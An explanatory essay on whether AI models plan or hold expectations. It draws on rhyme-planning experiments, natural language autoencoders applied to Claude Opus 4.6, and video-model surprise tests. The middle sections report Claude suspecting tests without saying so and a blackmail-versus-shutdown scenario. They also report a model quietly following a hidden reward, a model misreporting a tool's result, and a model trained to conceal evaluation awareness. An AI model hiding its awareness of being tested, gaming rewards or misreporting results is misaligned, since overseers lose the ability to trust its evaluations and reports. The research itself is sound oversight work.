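With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright, a more precise edit, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where the earlier experiment had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the tool may have reconstructed it imperfectly.

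The result is good evidence that the state at the line break influences the ending, but weaker evidence that the state is a plan for the last word, because the edit also changed what the poem was about. If a model's activations represent a mouse and some cheese, it might well mention a mouse somewhere in its next line, not necessarily at the end. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The original experiment has less of this problem, since suppressing "rabbit" led to another word that fitted the rhyme.

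### How far ahead do models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen began with the shortest possible plan, one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". They tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a". The 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and it had features for "accountant" that promoted "an" through other features.

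The small models failed even though they had the knowledge they needed. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, they correctly worked out that one dog was left, but then wrote "there are 1 dog".

The same models planned much less in couplets. Given 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words in the middle of the second line changed too, but the new words made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old ones had.

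*What's the plan?* reports more positive results for small models. It tests 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, it averages the activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme and adds the difference between the two averages. One steered model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" where it would otherwise have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, except for two that rhymed poorly even without steering.

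The paper also tests whether the middle of a line sets up its ending. With the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second deleted, the model has to fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the line that the word had to rhyme with. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate.

*What's the plan?* concludes that planning is universal in models with at least one billion weights, whereas Hanna and Ameisen conclude that it emerges as models get larger. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. *What's the plan?* accepts a small shift in how often a model writes "an", but a model can show such a shift and still usually write the wrong article. Both papers find that larger models plan more, and Hanna and Ameisen accept that even their weaker models have the beginnings of a planning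 mechanism.

How much a model anticipates later text also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks and measured how much information the activations over a prompt shared with the internal state behind each later token. The shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token when the models continued sentences in an invented grammar, but stayed high when they had to find a path through a network of numbered points. On short paths, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

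Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and a decoy. On short paths, the activations shared about 7.6 times as much information with the correct path that the model didn't take as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only about 1.5. A network can therefore encode a continuation it never writes, much as Claude encoded "habit" alongside "rabbit".

### Where is the plan?

Ma and Rui compared 14 models from three families. In ordinary prose, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, the probes did much better. So the models don't seem to encode distant words routinely.

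Ma and Rui swapped activations between poems and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When they replaced the activations there in all layers at once, the model used the other poem's rhyme 67% of the time. None of the other 13 models, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, did so more than 7% of the time. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

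In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break. In the early layers, replacing the activation at the last word changes the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this stops working, and replacing the activation at the line break starts to work. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect that any single-layer swap at the line break could produce. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, though steering on a larger set gave the same pattern. *What's the plan?* found that steering at the line break also worked well in Gemma 2 9B, so the arrangement is not unique to one model.

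In most models, only an edit at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. But the edit may make the model treat "brick" as if it were "pain", so that it writes the second line it would have written after a first line ending in "pain". Such an edit shows that the rhyme affects the middle of the second line, but not that the model had chosen anything before it started writing.

### Committing to an answer

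Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied how early a model's answer settles when it writes out its reasoning first. They gave Qwen3-4B simple sums and asked, for example, whether the total of four numbers was even. The model had to write five lines, with its answer on the last.

Before each token, they calculated how probable each verdict would be if it came next:

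δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

δ is positive when the model favours "yes" and negative when it favours "no". The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that δ never favours the other answer afterwards. At a δ of 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "no", or 88% against 12%.

On average, the model was committed to its answer 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. In the basic version, the answer settled at about token 26 and the verdict came at about token 43. The lead was shorter in a stricter repetition. When the task was to compare two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time, but just before the verdict δ always favoured the answer the model went on to give. δ therefore tracks the answer the model will write rather than the correct one. In eight cases the model had settled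 on a wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens before the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues use the word "commit" cautiously. They identify the moment of commitment only in retrospect, as the point after which the model's favoured answer no longer changes. This doesn't show that the remaining reasoning was irrelevant. And δ measures which answer the model would give if it had to stop now, which could be a mere disposition. Simple linear readouts recovered δ from the activations, with correlations of about 0.95 for prompts of the same form. But the correlation fell to about 0.4 when a readout trained on other prompts was applied to a new wording. Steering shifted δ slightly and rarely changed the answer.

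### Expectation or intention?

If the line ended in another word, the "rabbit" state would have been wrong as an expectation but only unfulfilled as an intention. The words in the middle of the line don't show which it was, although the definitions of planning rely on them. Poets prepare for their rhymes, so a model that only predicts poems will do better if it predicts that the poet is preparing to rhyme with "rabbit" and assigns higher probability to words that lead there. When the same model writes, its predictions become the text, so it could meet every condition for planning while only predicting what a poet would write.

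A model trained only to predict text performs the same computation at the line break whether it or a person will write the next line. The activations are identical, so if the state is an intention, something else must make it one, perhaps how the model acquired it. If a state's function depends on its history, as Millikan holds, then training on other people's text gives the state the function of matching the text that follows, which is the function of an expectation. Reinforcement learning on the model's own text rewards a state for what it brings about, which is closer to the function of an intention. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model may face more pressure to plan when it has to continue from its own mistakes, because in ordinary training the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model failed to prepare for it.

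An experimenter could also test whether a model intends a word or only expects it by supplying text that conflicts with that word. Suppose a model is about to write "an accountant", and the experimenter supplies "a" instead of "an". An expectation should change with the new evidence, whereas someone who firmly intends to mention an accountant can still write "a trained accountant". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, even the best models produced the intended word only 30–40% of the time. In the task about animals, the small models kept the right number despite the wrong verb, but the two largest often changed the number to match the verb. That looks more like revising a forecast than pursuing a goal. But grammar may have outweighed the goal, and the score compared only the next word, so it would have missed a phrase like "a trained accountant".

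Another test could use a difference between expecting and intending. Someone can think a line is 60% likely to end in "rabbit" and 30% likely to end in "habit", but can't sensibly intend both endings. An experimenter could let a model finish each of many couplets a hundred times from the same line break. If the strength of each candidate word's features matched how often the line ended in that word, the model's state at the line break would resemble a forecast. If the model ended the line with "rabbit" nearly every time, even after the experimenter had changed the line's first few words, that state would look more like an intention.

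It is harder to vary the model's reasons for writing a word separately from its evidence that the word will appear. Telling the model that the reader dislikes rabbits gives it a reason to avoid "rabbit", but also makes the word less likely to appear. An experimenter can separate the two only when somebody else writes the line. The experimenter could let the model read a second line that heads towards "habit", and check whether the "rabbit" state fades as the evidence against "rabbit" builds up. If it did, the state would be behaving as an expectation in a case where it could not cause the word to appear.

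Intending and expecting are compatible. People who intend to do something usually expect to do it, so evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to write "rabbit" is not evidence against its having expected to. The state that δ measures in Qwen3-4B is a poorer candidate for an intention, because altering it rarely changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe δ as closer to a forecast than to a belief, and just before the verdict it correctly predicted the model's answer even when the model was wrong about the sum.

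## Can a model suspect something about its situation without saying so?

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these figures to show that a model that mentions being tested less often may suspect tests less often, or may suspect them just as often without saying so.

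Asking a model afterwards doesn't settle what it suspected at the time. Even a person asked "Was that a trick question?" may put the clues together only then. Knowing which conversations were tests doesn't settle it either, because a model can fail to recognise a test or mistake a real request for one. To find out what was active while the model was answering, researchers have to look at its activations.

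### From an activation to words and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce a free description of an activation, so unlike a probe they could turn up a suspicion that nobody was looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two further copies of the language model they are studying. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

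L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and AR(z) is the reconstruction of h from z. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer AR(z) is to h.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², where L is the reconstruction error and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions had an error of 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

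Copies of the model can't describe activations in words without preparation, because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained them on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries and was told to say what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text broke off. So the verbaliser learned from the start to write as if describing thoughts, whether or not that suits activations. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

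### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

The garbled runs show that the objective doesn't require a meaningful description, let alone a true one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an invented example. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half, in which case the second half could be false without making the reconstruction any worse. Similarly, in a description of a suspicion, "this resembles a benchmark question" could help rebuild the activation while "the model believes it is being tested" adds nothing.

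Training somewhat favours true descriptions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the effect was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they described broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens.

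*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures the difference between finding the right activation and describing it correctly. The reconstructor of one released autoencoder, used as a judge, ranked the true account of an activation above an account of another activation in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was a fluent account with a single false claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The false claims were about the conversation, which anyone can check. The paper did not test claims about the model's own processing, such as whether it suspected something.

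There seems to be little basis so far for the worry that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code in which ordinary words carried a hidden meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, and Denamganaï also found no sign of a code in a rewriting test.

### The study of Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to. Its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

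To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gathered transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. An automated grader, which agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples, then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

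Awareness measured in this way exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. Anthropic's figures include 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, Claude never stated any awareness. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test.

The method flags a transcript if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so it is sensitive to rare errors. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If 0.6% of descriptions mentioned a test, scattered at random across transcripts, it would flag 26%. That figure could therefore come from isolated mentions, without Claude suspecting a test throughout any transcript.

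To estimate how often the measure gives false alarms, the researchers applied it to 50 transcripts from people at Anthropic using Claude for programming. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, so they set the threshold at 5%. But two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% could still be noise. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified contrasts more clearly with ordinary conversations on claude.ai, where the measure flagged less than 1%.

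### Testing for a belief that nobody can observe

Nobody can observe whether Claude suspected a test, so the researchers couldn't compare their measure with the truth. Instead, they changed things that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker, and checked whether the measure changed in the same direction. Comparing tests with real use was one of three such checks.

For the second check, they took the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added this difference to the activations, and fell on all six when they subtracted it. The six included two sets of exam questions on which Claude never stated any awareness. They also re-examined nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit. Measured awareness was almost zero to begin with on six of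 them, and on the other three it fell steadily as they subtracted more.

They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. One chemistry question began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and offered four lettered answers. In the rewritten version, someone who has just made a compound in the lab casually asks which of four isomers it is. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within noise.

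The three checks make it hard to dismiss the measure as random invention, but they provide less evidence about what the measured state is. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represented only how artificial a prompt was, or whether it was formatted like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. The chemistry question became less like an exam as well as more like a real request. Steering is also partly circular, because the added direction came from a prompt about being tested. If a researcher inserts "this is a test" into an activation and the verbaliser then mentions a test, the verbaliser has read the insertion correctly, but Claude might never have entered that state by itself. Subtracting the direction is more informative, because it made existing mentions of testing rarer.

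Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions, and they don't claim that the measure is calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean that Claude put the chance of a test at 20%, or that it suspected a test in a fifth of the transcripts. A different number of sampled tokens would have given a different score.

In the blackmail test, Claude said it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected that suspicion. The researchers' main explanation is that a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss the few sentences in which Claude mentions a test. But descriptions of tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test either. Either the relevant state is very brief, or it sits at a layer the autoencoder doesn't read, or the verbaliser leaves it out. The absence of suspicion from the descriptions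 is therefore weak evidence that Claude had none.

### A mistaken presumption about the user

A model can also presume things about its user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker early on, before the message mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations the researchers examined, the descriptions named the language Claude would switch to well before it switched, and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

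The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired a translated question with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. Training on them would explain why Claude learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

This case has two advantages over evaluation awareness as an example of an unverbalised presumption. The evidence from the training data doesn't depend on the verbaliser, and the state obviously affected the output. The state also seems capable of error, because spurious cues led it to present users as Russian speakers. A sceptic could still say that the state only prepared the model to write in Russian. Descriptions that mention the user fit the training history better, but the verbaliser might have added the user because a Russian-speaking user would naturally explain an upcoming change of language.

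### Rewards for even numbers

In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without further instructions, it always gave one. But when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, the model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the descriptions, the model knew that even numbers earned a reward, suspected an alignment test and had not yet settled on an odd or even answer.

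The researchers then steered Claude with an edited description, as they had done with the couplet's rabbit, this time changing "reward" to "penalty". They steered at a single token, the closing bracket of the line about the reward. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random direction of the same kind. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the effect is harder to explain as a simple push towards certain words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what Claude believed about its situation before it chose a number.

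Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have responded as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The state is then causally connected to the answer, but it could as easily be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs as a belief. The experiment also didn't examine Claude's alleged suspicion that it was being tested, since the researchers edited only the information about rewards in the descriptions. The behaviour is also fragile, as small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public service.

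### An answer of 491 and a tool that returned 492

In the arithmetic case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple calculation and told it to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model seems to have worked out the answer before it called the tool. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, even though its instructions told it to report results accurately.

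The descriptions suggested Claude had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think Claude registered the discrepancy at that moment and had not planned to mislead anyone.

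The evidence is equally consistent with Claude expecting the tool to return 491 and with Claude believing that the sum is 491. A person can believe that a sum is 491 without having any expectation about what a particular calculator will return. An experimenter could distinguish the two by announcing in advance that the tool always adds one. An expectation about the tool should then change to 492, but a belief about the sum should not.

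### Reading an activation or guessing from it

The verbaliser is itself a language model, so its description of an activation may include inferences drawn from its own training. Suppose Claude's activation encodes only an engineer, an affair and a shutdown. A verbaliser trained on text about AI safety tests could infer that the scenario is a test and attribute that inference to Claude.

A model trained to read another model's activations may report its own knowledge instead of the other model's. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in activation oracles, which learn to answer questions about another model's activations by training on questions with known answers. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier methods of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained reader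 of Llama's activations answered 64% correctly, but so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. They then taught a reader facts about invented people without teaching them to the model it was reading. The reader still gave those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of question, so it was reporting its own knowledge.

A reader can also recover the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as anyone who had it could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion, and argues that common training questions encourage guessing because the activations often don't contain the answers. As a remedy, it trains the reader on questions about a later part of the target's reasoning, where the earlier text doesn't reveal the answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles' answers come with no indication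 of how certain they are, and reports a finding by Jakkli and colleagues that about half of some oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that an oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in an activation.

Autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they aren't asked leading questions. An oracle asked whether a user is Russian can answer "yes" by chance, whereas a verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted had no question to suggest it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a verbaliser given one activation has less to draw inferences from than a model given the whole transcript, but they acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle describe things that are not in the activation.

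Success at finding hidden information doesn't always rule out guessing. In one exercise, an automated investigator tried to discover the secret motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude. With an autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. But the autoencoder's verbaliser had started as a copy of the same altered model, so it could have got the motive from its own weights, much as Li's readers did with facts about the invented people.

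*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a better-controlled result. It uses copies of four models, each fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and verbalisers trained only on the original models. The secret word appeared in the verbalisers' descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. The descriptions differed between copies of the same model that had processed identical text, so neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain the difference.

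Autoencoders can also reveal information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of the 32 ways they asked, it did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. They also made the descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims about the text at the end of training. But further ordinary training improved reconstruction while making the descriptions worse at revealing some things, including a book's period, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a better account of what a model has detected.

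A correct description may still not explain a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's response. In one example, Google's Gemma misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when its inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The agent predicted such effects no better with autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The natural language descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. Likewise, a description might be right that Claude suspected a test in the blackmail scenario without showing whether that was why it spared Kyle.

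For Opus 4.6, subtracting the testing direction made the verbaliser's descriptions mention tests less often, even though the prompts still contained the same engineers, affairs and exam questions. This is some evidence that the verbaliser wasn't just guessing from those details, and that its mentions of tests depended at least partly on something else in the activations.

### "I am being tested" or "this looks like a test"

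A model might represent that a text resembles a test without suspecting that it is being tested, just as a student working through old exam papers at home recognises exam questions without thinking that anyone is examining her. A text can resemble a test when the model is not being tested, as is probably the case when a real user pastes in a multiple-choice question.

The grading in the Opus 4.6 study blurred this difference. The graders tried to separate references to a test from descriptions of a task's format, but they counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and a model can recognise its style without any view about who is asking. The phrase "This is a safety evaluation context", from the blackmail test, is much closer to a suspicion. The overall percentages are difficult to interpret because they combine the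 two kinds.

Probes for evaluation awareness have had the same problem, separate from the wording effects Noël found. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, labelling benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as real use. She then rewrote real users' messages in the format of benchmark questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When she trained another probe on examples in which format and purpose varied independently, it misclassified only 7.2%.

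The second probe had probably learned to recognise a data set rather than real evaluation awareness. Its conversational "tests" were the opening lines of dialogues from a comprehension data set, and it classified all of them as tests, although an ordinary opening line contains no sign that it belongs to one. Devbunova describes these examples as an approximation and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

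Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to show when it recognised a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on more than 160,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol then served as a label for each response, but it means the recognition was not completely hidden.

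When nobody told the model whether it was being tested, the symbol tended to appear on questions that looked like test questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used in safety testing. It was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked that something looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common on prompts where the original model had remarked that someone seemed to be evaluating it (−0.09).

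Direct statements had a much larger effect. Telling the model in the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench to 94.3%. Telling it that the interaction was not an evaluation lowered the rate on MMLU to 0.1%, although the questions looked the same. A state that represented only the questions' appearance should not have changed. Telling the model that it was deployed left the MMLU rate at 98.3%, which makes sense because people can also test a deployed model.

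The look of a question may trigger a state whose role in the network is to mark an evaluation, just as the toy unit fired after two As but arguably meant that B was coming. If a state's content depends only on its usual cause, this state is about the look of the question. If content depends on how the network uses the state and on what other evidence can change it, "I am being tested" describes the state better. However, the trained model might simply have been applying a rule about the symbol to whatever the system prompt said, which would be acceptance without belief.

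Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether existing tools could predict the symbol from earlier activations. They tried probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into scores for words. Across four data sets, the best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 (0.5 is guessing), and all three were close to guessing on at least one data set. The researchers built the tools on the original model, so changes from the later training may explain some of the failure. The model may also have recognised some tests only after the points where the tools read its activations. The researchers did not try natural language autoencoders.

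Separating evidence from appearance in the same way would be useful for Opus 4.6. The realistic rewrites changed both a question's format and its apparent purpose. An experimenter could instead leave the chemistry question and its four lettered answers unchanged, and put them after a long exchange in which a chemist explains what compound she has just made and what she needs it for. If the descriptions then stopped mentioning a test, the question's format could not explain why they had mentioned one before.

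## Does surprise in a video model show that it expected something?

In 1985, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues showed babies of five and a half months a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers put a box in the screen's path. The screen rose, hiding the box, and then either stopped at it, after 120 degrees, or swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. This suggested that they expected the hidden box to stop the screen, even though babies of that age can't say what they expect and don't usually search for a hidden toy.

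Psychologists call this the violation-of-expectation method. Computer scientists have adapted it for video models such as V-JEPA, which have no words either, by measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

### What a long look shows

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend the method in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. They use "surprise" to mean only that an infant has detected a violation, since infants rarely make surprised faces at these events. They accept that a long look can have simpler causes, which each experiment has to rule out. For example, the infants might just have liked watching the screen's full swing, but they didn't look longer at it when the box stood outside the screen's path.

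In another experiment, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window but never appeared in the window. Babies looked longer at this than at a short rabbit, which would not have reached the window. If they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally long at both events. Presumably they had worked out that one rabbit went in and another came out. A preference for some visual feature can't easily explain this change, because the events themselves were the same.

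Infants also look longer at possible events that conflict with their own mistaken rules. From about six and a half months, they expect a box to stay up if at least half of its base rests on a support. A month later, they look longer when a box balances on a narrow support under the middle third of its base, although this is physically possible. Their looking therefore follows their rule rather than physics, as it should if it reflects an expectation that can be wrong.

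In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) answers "not anymore". He objects that people stare out of fear or dislike as well as surprise, and that someone can be surprised without having the particular knowledge a researcher is testing for. He also cites a computer model by Schöner and Thelen that reproduced the swinging-screen results using only activation and inhibition, without any concept of an object.

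Other measures give mixed support. *Investigating looking and social looking measures* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) reports that six-month-olds looked longer both at a new object and at one that the experimenters had secretly switched. Only the infants' social looking differed between the two cases. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* reports that pupil size revealed expectations about hidden objects in 18-month-olds but not in 10-month-olds.

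Margoni and colleagues reply that many of the simpler explanations rely on far-fetched assumptions about how infants take in a scene. Their best evidence seems to be the experiments with hints and mistaken rules, because the infants' response changed with what the infants had reason to expect. A video model's prediction error would be better evidence that the model expected something if it changed in the same way.

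### How V-JEPA predicts

V-JEPA has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns a video into vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. During training, the researchers hide large blocks of the video. The encoder processes what remains, and the predictor estimates the vectors for the hidden blocks. A second copy of the encoder, which changes more slowly, processes the whole video and supplies the target vectors. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to these targets.

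To test the model, Garrido and colleagues gave it the first few frames of a short clip and had it predict the vectors for the rest. Their surprise score, S, is the prediction error:

S = ‖predicted vectors − encoded vectors‖₁

The right-hand side is the sum of the differences between matching entries, ignoring their signs. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.7) and the encoder later gives (0.5, 0.6), then S = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

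The researchers then compared pairs of videos that differed in only one event. A ball might roll behind a screen and come out in one video but never reappear in the other. The model got a pair right if its average error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. Untrained networks of the same design mostly scored close to 50%. In a more detailed comparison, a smaller V-JEPA model scored 98% on GRASP's videos about whether objects have support. However, it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity, collisions or colour constancy in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are weak evidence about its expectations, because understanding those videos requires remembering an earlier clip,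 and V-JEPA can process only a few seconds at a time.

The 98% also doesn't reflect how small the differences were. In the IntPhys videos about objects that vanish or appear from nowhere, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Scores within each group typically varied from video to video by more than the gap between these averages. So the ordinary content of a scene affected the error at least as much as the violation did, and the violation was easy to detect only because the videos came in matched pairs.

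The error also spikes when an object enters the picture, although nothing impossible has happened. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues filtered out such spikes by keeping the lowest error across several context lengths. On the other two benchmarks, they chose whichever length worked best for each property, though using a single length lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. These are reasonable ways to find out what a model can do, but they mean that the raw error is not a direct measure of surprise.

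A high error, like a token's high surprisal, may not mean that an expectation failed. Suppose one entry in a vector will be 0 if a walker turns left and 1 if she turns right, and both are equally likely. A predictor that has to give a single number might output 0.5. Its error will then be 0.5 whichever way she turns, although it did not favour either direction.

### Harder scenes and children's video

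In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested the models on more realistic scenes, with four videos per scene. In one example, a ball rolls down a path that either contains a brick or is clear, and it either changes course or rolls straight on. Each movement is possible in only one of the two settings, so a model can't do well just by having a higher error for one of the movements. The original IntPhys has a similar design, so a higher error for one movement is unlikely to explain V-JEPA's 98% score on it.

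On the new scenes, V-JEPA's score fell to 53.75%. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.51%, and people scored 96.44%. Each model's score is its best from several settings. The new videos hide objects for longer and often use a moving camera, so poor memory may explain part of the drop. A model could expect a hidden ball to persist for a second or two in a plain scene and still fail on these videos.

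*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a model would learn more from video that resembles a child's experience. Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while three comparison models scored 52–54%. When they plotted the error frame by frame for two example pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos looked much alike, even for the pair that every model got right. Small amounts of noise could therefore decide which video had the higher average error.

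The recordings cover only a fraction of what a child sees and nothing of what a child feels or does. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by moving around and handling things.

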